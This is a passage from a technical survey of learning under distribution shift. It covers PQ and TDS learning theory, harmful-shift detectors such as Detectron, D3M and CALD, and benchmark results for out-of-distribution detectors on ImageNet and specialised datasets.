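All these guarantees assume that the true rule is in C. If a user assumes a threshold but the true rule is an interval that ends at 1.2, Rejectron accepts the input at 1.5 and misclassifies it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in C is wrong on even a small share η of both training and test data, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the false alarm rate are both below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

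A larger class C is more likely to contain the true rule, but the training data then determine fewer labels outside the sample. If C contains every possible rule, they determine none. For a neural network with a VC dimension of one million, trained on 50,000 examples, ε* is about 43, so the bounds guarantee nothing.

The true rule must also give every test input a label. For example, a photograph of an airplane has a correct label if the question is "Is this a cat?", but not if the only choices are cat and dog.

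### A practical test for harmful shift

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simpler method on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier to recognise eight lowercase letters and another to tell training images from test images, then rejected the images that the second classifier rated most likely to be test data. This kept both errors and false alarms low when half the test images were capitals, and when half were near-identical copies of eight images that the letter classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but is trained without test inputs, worked on the capitals but failed on the copies.

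*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) builds on Rejectron's idea with Detectron, a test that works for ordinary networks and decision trees. Detectron takes a small batch of unlabelled inputs and raises an alarm if the deployed model's predictions on them may no longer be reliable. It trains a new model of the same type to match the original training labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on the batch. Disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one training label right, and training stops early if accuracy on held-out ID data falls by more than 5%. Detectron then trains up to four more models to disagree with the deployed model on the inputs where no earlier one has.

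A flexible network can eventually learn to disagree on ID inputs too, so the amount of disagreement alone is weak evidence of a shift. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 batches of fresh ID data and raises an alarm if the test batch produces more disagreement than 95% of them. A variant measures how widely the models' combined predictions are spread over the classes (their entropy). The table shows how often this variant detected a shift at a false alarm rate of 5%, with the best result among seven other tests in brackets.

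| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected images | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

All three shifts lower the model's accuracy, so these results don't show whether Detectron raises false alarms when a shift is harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes how it can. If the new models are too flexible, they can disagree with the deployed model on the batch even where it is right. Similarly, in the threshold example, a learner that allows intervals treats the label at 1.5 as open when it is settled.

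### What followed

Detectron needs the training data and new training runs for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with D3M, which gives the network a probabilistic last layer and draws many alternative predictions from it. D3M raises an alarm if the largest disagreement with the average prediction is unusually high. On hospital admissions, it rarely raised an alarm over several years in which accuracy hardly changed, and it detected a harmful shift towards older patients. But its results varied widely between runs. With 50 heart patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time (with a standard deviation of 33 points), compared with 82% for Detectron's disagreement test. This comparison gives D3M an advantage, because it ran at a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures match those from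 2022 at 5%.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to foundation models for tables, which read a labelled dataset as part of their input and need no training on it. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to disagree with its own predictions on a test batch while staying correct on some labelled ID examples. If the batch is ID, these two aims conflict and the loss on the labelled examples stays high. CALD therefore raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

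They tested CALD on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. With one of the two models, TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the other 71% of the time. On the seven harmless shifts, it raised no alarm on at least 87% of batches for three, 76% and 42% for two more, and 0% for the last two. They chose the learning rate partly with known OOD data, so their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover these results. A fixed rate performed similarly on average.

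Monitors raise false alarms on harmless shifts because, without test labels, they can't tell which inputs the model gets wrong. A shift changes accuracy only by moving probability onto or away from those inputs. For example, a model that predicts 1 at 1.5 is right if the true interval ends at 2 and wrong if it ends at 1.2. The training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so any monitor that catches the harmful shift also raises a false alarm on the harmless one.

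## Can a whole test set be certified before its predictions are trusted?

Because PQ learning is so hard to compute, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose an easier task, in which the learner may reject the test set as a whole. They call it TDS learning. The data are the same as in PQ learning, with training distribution P, test distribution Q and a true rule f from a known class C. The learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier h. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

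- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, h has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- **Completeness:** if Q is the same as P, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every Q, but completeness applies only when Q equals P. If they differ, the learner may reject, even if the difference is harmless. The algorithms usually assume something about P, for example that the training inputs are standard Gaussian.

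Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner with its error and false alarm rates each limited to ε/3, and rejects the test set if the PQ learner abstains on more than ε/2 of the inputs. Without a shift, the PQ learner abstains on at most about ε/3 of them, so the test set passes. If a test set passes, wrong predictions and abstentions together make up at most ε of Q, given enough test inputs.

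A learner could also check directly that P and Q are the same, but with d features this takes a number of examples exponential in d. To trust h's predictions, it is enough to know, as with Rejectron, that no rule in C both fits the training data and disagrees with h on many test inputs. A TDS learner has to prove that no such rule exists, and a failed search like Detectron's doesn't prove that.

### When no rule is perfect

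Real labels seldom follow a rule in C exactly, and the best rule may change between training and use. Klivans and colleagues measure both problems with the smallest sum of training and test error that a single rule can achieve:

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in C}\big[\text{err}_P(f)+\text{err}_Q(f)\big].$$

Soundness then allows a test error of up to a constant times λ, plus ε. The learner can't compute λ because it has no test labels, so the user has to assume that λ is small.

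No algorithm can avoid this dependence. Suppose Q = P and the training labels follow f exactly. If the test labels also follow f, the learner must accept and return a classifier with error at most ε. If the labels of 10% of the test inputs are flipped, the learner receives the same data, so it accepts again, and its classifier is wrong on at least 10% − ε of Q. Since f makes no training errors and is wrong on 10% of Q, λ is at most 10%. The factor in front of λ therefore can't be below 1. Klivans and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which all the test labels flip.

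### Matching moments

Their most general method compares moments. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as $x_1^2x_3$, and its degree is the number of factors, here three. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Estimate the moments of the test inputs up to degree 2k. Reject if any of them is not close to its value under P.
2. Otherwise, accept. Fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, which are −1 or 1, by least squares, and predict the sign of p.

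If the training and test inputs have matching moments up to degree 2k, two polynomials of degree k that are close on the training inputs are about equally close on the test inputs. This is because their squared difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of those moments. Comparing the moments requires no labels.

The true rule f is not a polynomial, because it jumps from −1 to 1. A polynomial can fit f well on training inputs and still be far from it in a region that only test inputs reach. Klivans and colleagues therefore require sandwiching polynomials, a pair of degree k with $p_{\text{down}}\le f\le p_{\text{up}}$ at every point and a small average squared gap under P. Then

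$$(p-f)^2\le 2(p-p_{\text{down}})^2+2(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2.$$

Both terms on the right are polynomials, so if their averages are small in training, they are also small on the test set. The left-hand side is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so its average is an upper limit on the error rate.

For example, suppose each training input is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and f is 1 for inputs of at least 4 and −1 otherwise. The polynomials −1 and −1 + 2(x/4)⁴ sandwich f, and their squared gap averages 4 × 105/4⁸ = 0.0064, because the eighth moment of a standard normal is 105. A learner that always predicts −1 is wrong only on inputs of 4 or more. If the test inputs also have an eighth moment of 105, at most 105/4⁸ = 0.16% of them can be 4 or more. If 5% of the test inputs were at 5, the eighth moment would be nearly 20,000, and the learner would reject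 the test set.

The amount of computation depends on the degree. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, and the number grows roughly like $d^{2k}$.

### Counting the inputs in doubt

A more direct method works for some halfspaces. A halfspace is a classifier with a flat boundary. It outputs 1 if v·x ≥ τ and −1 otherwise, where the unit vector v gives the direction and τ the offset. If τ = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous. The disagreement-region method then has three steps:

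1. Estimate v from the training data to within a small angle.
2. Find the disagreement region, which contains every input on which two halfspaces within that angle of the estimate give different labels.
3. Reject if more than a share ε of the test inputs fall in this region. Otherwise, accept and use the estimated halfspace.

The training data determine the label of every input outside the region, so the error rate can't exceed the share of test inputs inside it, whatever Q is. With 100 Gaussian features and an angle of 0.001 radians, the region contains about 0.8% of the training distribution. A learner with ε = 2% therefore accepts when there is no shift. It also accepts if every test input is ten times as large as usual, because the region depends only on an input's direction. Moment matching would reject that test set, although the shift is harmless.

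The method fails for general halfspaces. If v·x must exceed 10 for the label to be 1, practically every Gaussian training input is labeled −1, so the data contain no information about v. With 100 features, nearly half of Gaussian inputs have length at least 10, and each would be labeled 1 for some v. The disagreement region then contains nearly half of P, and the learner would reject even without a shift.

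Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods. If the training sample contains both labels, the learner estimates the halfspace and counts the test inputs in doubt. If the sample contains only one label, the learner first checks the test inputs' moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε), then always predicts that label. As in the example with the eighth moment, this check limits how many test inputs can lie far out in any direction.

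The table gives the running times. "Exact" means λ = 0, and "noisy" allows any λ. A decision tree of size s classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features.

| Class | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Log-concave | Noisy | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
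| General halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Noisy | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Noisy | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | Noisy | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

(Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a cube. Here they must also have mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The tilde hides logarithmic factors.)

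For 100 features and ε = 5%, the second row comes to about a million steps and the third to about 10⁸⁰⁰, if we set the hidden constants and logarithmic factors to 1.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) shows that the result in the second row is close to the best possible for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as most known methods do. The hard cases are rules that give nearly every training input the same label. A test distribution can then match many moments of the Gaussian and still have some mass far out in one hidden direction, where the labels differ.

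Certification becomes easier if each label makes up at least a share ε of the training data. For intersections of homogeneous halfspaces with ℓ and ε fixed, the running time is then polynomial in d, with an exponent that no longer depends on ℓ or ε. The learner builds a list of candidates that all fit the training data, one of which is also nearly right on the test data. If the candidates agree on nearly all test inputs, the learner can return any of them; otherwise, it rejects the test set.

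### Certification can be harder than learning

For some classes, checking a test set takes far more data than learning the rule. Two examples are convex sets with Gaussian training inputs, where the label says whether an input lies inside the set, and monotone functions of uniform bits, where switching a bit on never turns the output off. Ordinary learning takes time of about $2^{\sqrt d}$ for both, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues prove that for large d, a TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples, even if the labels are exact. At d = 10,000, this lower bound is $2^{400}$ examples, while the time for ordinary learning is about $2^{100}$ by the same estimate.

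The following construction shows why convex sets are hard. Let Q be the uniform distribution on M points drawn from a Gaussian, where M is huge but finite. In high dimensions, a flat cut can remove any one of these points without removing the others or any noticeable share of the Gaussian distribution. Cutting off a random half of the points this way leaves a convex set that contains practically every training input. A test sample from Q much smaller than √M probably contains no repeats, so it looks exactly like a fresh Gaussian sample. The learner therefore has to accept it, even though half of the test points have the other label and the learner can't tell which.

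The assumptions about P are also hard to remove. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such assumptions TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning, up to polynomial factors. The paper shows how to build a PQ learner from any TDS learner. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier and never abstains.

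If the TDS learner rejects, that is evidence that P and Q differ. As test inputs replace the m inputs of a training sample one at a time, the probability of rejection rises from near 0 to near 1, so some single replacement must raise it by about 1/m. This gives a weak test of whether one input came from P or Q. Combining many such tests divides the space into three kinds of region. In some, the TDS learner accepts, and the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier. In others, nearly all inputs come from Q, so the PQ learner abstains. In the rest, nearly all inputs come from P, so errors there hardly affect the test set.

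TDS learning of halfspaces with arbitrary training data is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Klivans and colleagues also found that a learner can avoid this difficulty if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently in the PQ sense under any training distribution. This might be practical where a simulator can label any input, but few hospitals could provide labels for made-up patient data.

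### Testing only what the classifier needs

Moment matching doesn't take the learned classifier into account, so it may reject a test set because of a difference that has no effect on the predictions. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, first train h and then test its localized discrepancy,

$$\sup_{f\in C}\Big[P_{x\sim Q}\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big)-P_{x\sim P}\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big)\Big].$$

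This is the most that a shift can increase the disagreement between h and any rule in C. If it is small, the test error of h is at most its training error plus λ and a small remainder.

The check compares the Chow parameters of h on training and test inputs. These are the averages of h(x) times each low-degree product of features. With labels of −1 and 1, the probability that h and f disagree is (1 − E[hf])/2. Replacing f by one of the two polynomials that sandwich it turns E[hf] into a sum of Chow parameters, with an error of at most the average gap between the polynomials. It is therefore enough for the average gap to be small, even if the average squared gap is not.

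This weaker condition makes certification exponentially faster for logical circuits of fixed depth with uniform bits as training inputs. It also gives a much tighter error bound. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 2% of training inputs and 2% of test inputs, so that λ = 4%. The original moment-matching theorem limits the test error to 32λ + ε, which is more than 100%. The new limit is λ plus the lowest possible training error, which together make 6%, plus a term of order ε.

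A test can be even simpler if training has already located the boundary of the true rule. For intersections of halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs and both labels common enough, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that a well-trained h can differ from the true rule only near h's boundary or far from the origin. The tester counts the test inputs near h's boundary and checks that few lie far from the origin. This takes polynomial time, so a user could check a model without the computing power that went into training it.

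It also accepts many harmless shifts. Completeness holds for every test distribution that has a bounded fourth moment in each direction and no sharp concentration along any line, even if it has heavy tails or several clusters. But the labels must be almost perfect. The theorem allows a λ of only about $e^{-\ell/\varepsilon}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For two halfspaces and ε = 10%, that is about two in a billion.

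Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the training error from the bound. The learner may accept only if, for every rule f in C,

$$P_{x\sim Q}\big(h(x)\ne f(x)\big)\le \text{err}_P(f)+\varepsilon.$$

Let f be the rule that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the disagreement between h and f on Q. The condition limits this disagreement to the training error of f plus ε, so the test error of h is at most λ + ε. In the example above, that is 4% + ε. The label-flipping argument shows that no algorithm can lower the factor in front of λ below 1. The classifier may have to be random, meaning it sometimes gives different labels to the same input.

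Known algorithms can meet this stricter condition in about the same time as before, but Stavropoulos proves that statistical-query algorithms need time $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ for halfspaces with noisy labels and Gaussian training inputs. For 100 features and ε = 5%, that is about 10⁴⁰ steps if the hidden constant is 1. The best known algorithm takes $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, so the time needed lies somewhere between these two bounds.

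### Tolerating small shifts

High moments are very sensitive to outliers. Suppose a million test inputs are standard normal except for one, which equals 100. That input alone adds 10¹⁰ to the eighth moment, which would otherwise be about 105. Moment matching therefore rejects the whole set, although the outlier can cause at most one wrong prediction.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* replaces matching with a one-sided condition. For every polynomial p of degree k, the average of p² on the test inputs must not exceed a fixed multiple of its average under P. If some polynomial violates this, there is a threshold for p² above which test inputs are much more common than training inputs. The algorithm removes the test inputs above that threshold and repeats until the condition holds. In the example, it would remove the single outlier and keep the rest.

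A TDS learner can accept the test set if only a few inputs have to be removed. Learners built this way accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most of order ε. This tolerance is modest, because if the labelling rule stays the same, a shift of that size can raise the error rate by at most the same amount. The learners may still reject a large shift that does no harm.

The same procedure gives PQ learners that abstain on the removed regions. They were the first to handle halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees in time that is not exponential in a power of d, when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform bits. For halfspaces with exact labels and Gaussian inputs, the running time is $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, the same as for TDS learning. With noisy labels, the error bound includes λ divided by the allowed false alarm rate. If λ is 1% and the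 user allows 10% false alarms, this term is of order 10%.

In 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this to classes for which only the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials is small. Their filter uses the trained classifier's Chow parameters, but it can't require them to match between the training and test sets. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. If the classifier outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, its average output, which is one of the Chow parameters, is 1/2 in training and 1 on the test set. A learner with few false alarms has to accept nearly all of [0, 1], so it can't remove this difference.

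The filter therefore allows the test averages of non-negative polynomials, taken separately for each predicted label, to be up to R times the training averages. In this example, R = 2 is enough. The transferred error can also grow by a factor of R. The method assumes that training inputs are hypercontractive, which means that the mean and variance of a low-degree polynomial limit how large its higher moments can be. This holds for Gaussian inputs and independent bits. For DNF formulas with s terms and uniform bits, the filter reduces the time for PQ learning from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ at a fixed error rate.

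### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions of numbers rather than labels, and measures error by the square root of the average squared difference. Its networks are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Such functions don't jump, so a polynomial can approximate them closely everywhere within a ball, and the proof needs no sandwiching polynomials.

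The learner doesn't need to know the training distribution exactly. In the faster version, the training inputs must lie within a ball and be hypercontractive. The algorithm represents each input by its similarity to reference examples from the training and test distributions, which avoids listing millions of polynomial terms. It then averages products of these similarities over the training inputs and over the test inputs, and rejects the test set if its averages are too large compared with the training averages. A slower version allows unbounded inputs if extreme values are rare enough.

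For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which turn any number into one between 0 and 1, the faster version runs in polynomial time if the weights are limited in size. For deeper Lipschitz networks, the bound on running time is exponential in a quantity that grows with width and depth and shrinks as ε increases. With 100 units in the first hidden layer, three layers of weights and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

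This is also the only setting here that must assume that very large test labels contribute little. Without this assumption, an input that occurs once in a million cases with a prediction error of a million could add a million to the average squared error, and most test samples would not contain it.

### Would a real test set pass?

A hospital could not simply apply these methods to its patient records, because the soundness proofs assume a particular form for the training distribution, and medical features are rarely Gaussian or independent. Klivans and colleagues note that for homogeneous halfspaces, the learner could also test this assumption and accept only if both the training and test inputs behave like log-concave data. This would protect the user from a false certificate, but many real datasets would probably fail the test even without any distribution shift.

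The limits on the class of rules are as restrictive as those on the distribution. A halfspace might describe a simple risk score, but the polynomial-time result for networks covers only those with one hidden layer. Modern image classifiers are much larger, and a certificate for a small network fitted to the same data would not apply to them.

There seem to be no reports of anyone running these algorithms on real data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* describes all earlier PQ and TDS algorithms as impractical for real-world use, because they either depended on hard computations or rejected test sets with tiny shifts. The later algorithms reduce both problems, but the only evidence for them is proofs and asymptotic running times, which leave out constants that could matter a great deal. The simplest tests, such as counting the test inputs near a classifier's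 boundary, look fast enough to try on real data. An experiment with labelled test sets could measure how often such a test rejects a shift that leaves accuracy unchanged, which the theorems don't determine.

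## What do the theorems say about detectors in use?

In a large enough domain space, every learner fails on some domain, but the proofs don't show how often such domains occur in practice. A detector can therefore do well on the few domains in a benchmark without contradicting the impossibility theorems. The useful question is which outliers detectors miss and whether the theory explains why.

### Near and far outliers

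The usual large-scale test is OpenOOD v1.5 with ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, as ID data. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, whose images people checked by hand to exclude ID objects. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, compared ten detectors on DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels. Their own method, OCO, checks whether the objects predicted for different parts of an image occurred together in training. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a larger network, EVA02-L, and reported the best one for each outlier set. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%.

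| Outlier set | Energy, DINOv2 | OCO, DINOv2 | Best of 21, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 83.6% | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| NINCO (near) | 64.7% | 57.7% | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 14.2% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 71.7% | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 39.5% | 28.6% | 5.8% |

With DINOv2, all ten detectors missed at least 78% of the outliers in SSB-hard. Better detection of far outliers doesn't always mean better detection of near ones. CoRP, one of the ten, missed only 13% of the outliers in Textures but 85% of those in SSB-hard, slightly more than the energy score did.

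The EVA02-L results are optimistic because the detector was chosen using the test outliers. The network was also trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images, which probably included the classes in SSB-hard.

Whether outliers are far in the sense of the distance theorems depends on the features that the detector uses, so a set that a benchmark calls "far" isn't necessarily far in that sense. *AOE* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.80 on the near sets and 0.78 on the far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector based on a vision–language model does better on the far outliers, with an AUROC of 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 1 on handwritten digits.

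Results also depend on what counts as ID. When Dai and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images of the same classes to the ID test data, OCO's average AUROC on DINOv2 fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The energy score's AUROC on SSB-hard fell from 0.64 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

### Outliers from inside the training source

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from labelling errors in the ImageNet validation data. Annotators found 655 images of things outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. These images went through the same collection process as the ID data, so a detector can't catch them by recognising a different source. They are unusually hard to detect, because people once mistook each of them for an ID class. Even the best combination of classifier and standard detector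 missed 64% of them.

These images are technically ID, since they come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet. If they make up about 1.3% of the training data, as they do of the validation data, then roughly 17,000 training images are similar mistakes. In this real dataset, ID inputs overlap with the outliers a user wants to catch.

Yet image features can separate most of these outliers if the detector has information about what to look for. Vision–language models represent images and words as comparable vectors. The NegLabel method compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image as an outlier if the ID names account for too little of the total similarity. The table gives the average miss rate over eight vision–language models at a false alarm rate of 5%.

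| Names available for outliers | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None (best standard score for each model) | 77.8% |
| Words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each ID class, listed by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the outliers | 13.8% |

Every row uses the same image vectors, so the whole improvement comes from better information about the outliers. The learner in the impossibility proofs does not have this information.

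### Tuning on outliers

OpenOOD sets aside some outliers for tuning. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test collections. OCO divides each image into six parts, the number that worked best on average across the outlier sets in a smaller experiment. Test outliers may therefore have influenced that choice too.

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much such tuning inflates results. They trained detectors on half of an outlier set and tested them on the other half, a common check against memorising images. They then trained the same detectors on all the other outlier sets and tested them on the same half. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100.

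| Detector | ImageNet, familiar set | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, familiar set | CIFAR-100, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain from fitting disappears when the outliers come from a new set. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse than one that never saw an outlier. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers caused no measurable inflation, so this common practice seems safe.

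Geometry explains most of the difference. Let Δ be the vector from the average ID feature to the average feature of the test outliers, measured relative to the spread of the data. A linear detector fitted to those outliers points along Δ and separates the average scores by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. A detector fitted to other sets points along their average direction, at an angle θ to Δ, and achieves only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

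$$\|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

For the full ImageNet features, the average length was 3.55 and the average cosine was 0.49. If the scores are Gaussian, these values imply AUROCs of about 0.99 on the familiar set and 0.89 on a new one, close to the measured 0.989 and 0.917.

The loss was larger when a detector's inputs showed which ID classes an outlier resembled. Detectors lost an average of 8.3 points on ImageNet when given the distances to all the class means in a fixed order, but 3.1 when given the same distances sorted by size. Learning that outliers look like certain ID classes helps a detector little when the next outliers resemble other classes.

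### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trace many failures of both feature-based scores (such as Mahalanobis) and logit-based scores (such as energy) to the classifier's training task.

Their network that gave dogs nearly the same features as cats had a Mahalanobis AUROC of only 0.537, but it was still 95% accurate on its ID classes. Its task didn't require it to distinguish cats from dogs.

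To look for this problem in larger models, Li and colleagues took the features of four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear "oracle" to separate ID features from those of a known outlier set. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes from ImageNet-21k, even the oracle made errors. A non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call these errors irreducible for any feature-based method.

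The features also contain directions that are irrelevant to a given set of outliers and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues found the directions along which the ID and outlier features together vary most, and kept only as many as gave the best results. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

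These directions don't transfer between outlier sets. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The impossibility proof for AUC relies on the same kind of conflict between outlier distributions. The experiment shows that this way of choosing a single score fails, but it doesn't rule out one that would do well on all three sets.

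Logit-based scores work poorly on ambiguous ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network rightly gives no single label high confidence. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks often classified striped textures with high confidence, although these textures belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 models and three outlier sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate.

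They found similar failures in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It missed 95–96% of examples based on image captions and 83–88% of examples based on questions about Wikipedia. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of the caption examples correctly. Missing them matters if the user wants to detect data from a new source, but matters less if the user only wants to avoid wrong answers.

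### Do larger models and other remedies help?

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies. One of them, outlier exposure, improved detection for most sets of new classes but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered or newly collected images of the ID classes, because the network had learned to be uncertain about many kinds of unfamiliar input. For a user who needs the model to classify such images correctly, the loss in accuracy may outweigh the improvement in detection.

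Adding an explicit outlier class helped only when the training outliers resembled later ones. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Combining feature and logit scores didn't consistently beat using either alone.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods use disagreement between plausible models as a sign that an input is OOD. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement disappears as ID data accumulate, even though outliers still exist. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more ID data. In the threshold example from PQ learning, every rule that fits the data gives the distant input at 1.5 the same label, so agreement doesn't show that an input is ID. But flexible networks can agree on ID inputs and still disagree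 elsewhere, so the last-layer experiment doesn't establish how large ensembles behave.

Scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability missed 77% of outliers with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even with that DINOv2 model, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best of six standard detectors did worse. Some of the improvement from pretraining may come from exposure to the outlier classes, since detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's classes.

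A better model of the ID data isn't necessarily a better detector either. Suppose ID inputs are normal with mean 0 and outliers are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the exact ID density gives an AUC of 0.86. A Gaussian centred far to the left fits the ID data badly, but it ranks smaller values as more ID-like and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUC. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet features: detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they made a Gaussian model fit the ID data less well.

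### Training on a single domain

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) use "domain" in its ordinary sense, to mean a subject area or type of image, such as satellite photographs, rather than a pair of distributions. They ask what information a classifier loses when all its training images are of one type.

Their theorem divides an input x into class features, which determine the label in training, and independent features that identify the image type. The network compresses x into a representation z by minimising

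$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where y is the label and mutual information I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Information about the image type increases the first term but doesn't help predict the label, so the best representation that still determines the label discards it. A classifier of tissue samples, for example, doesn't need to represent the fact that its input is a tissue sample.

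Real training doesn't carry out this minimisation exactly. The theorem also concerns information in the training distribution, and that information doesn't determine how a network represents inputs from outside the distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show a complete loss of information.

They trained networks on two thirds of the classes in each of 11 specialised datasets, including satellite images, food and tissue samples. The table gives the average AUROC for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ten of these datasets. The frozen features come from DINOv2 without further training.

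| Detector | New classes, same image type | Other image types |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen features | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| Frozen-feature filter, then nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.99 |

For a classifier of colon tissue, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 38% on handwritten digits and 96% on textures, though anyone could tell either from tissue. With the same network, the Mahalanobis score did much better on other image types, so the features still contained some of the relevant information. A filter on the frozen features recovers most of the rest. The filter does not help detect new classes of the same image type, such as an unfamiliar tissue, and those may matter more to a hospital.

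The average excludes a dataset of rocks, where unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, made the filter's threshold too lenient. Flagging 2% of training images instead of 1% reduced its FPR95 on other image types from 52.5% to 27.9%.

### No fixed ranking of detectors

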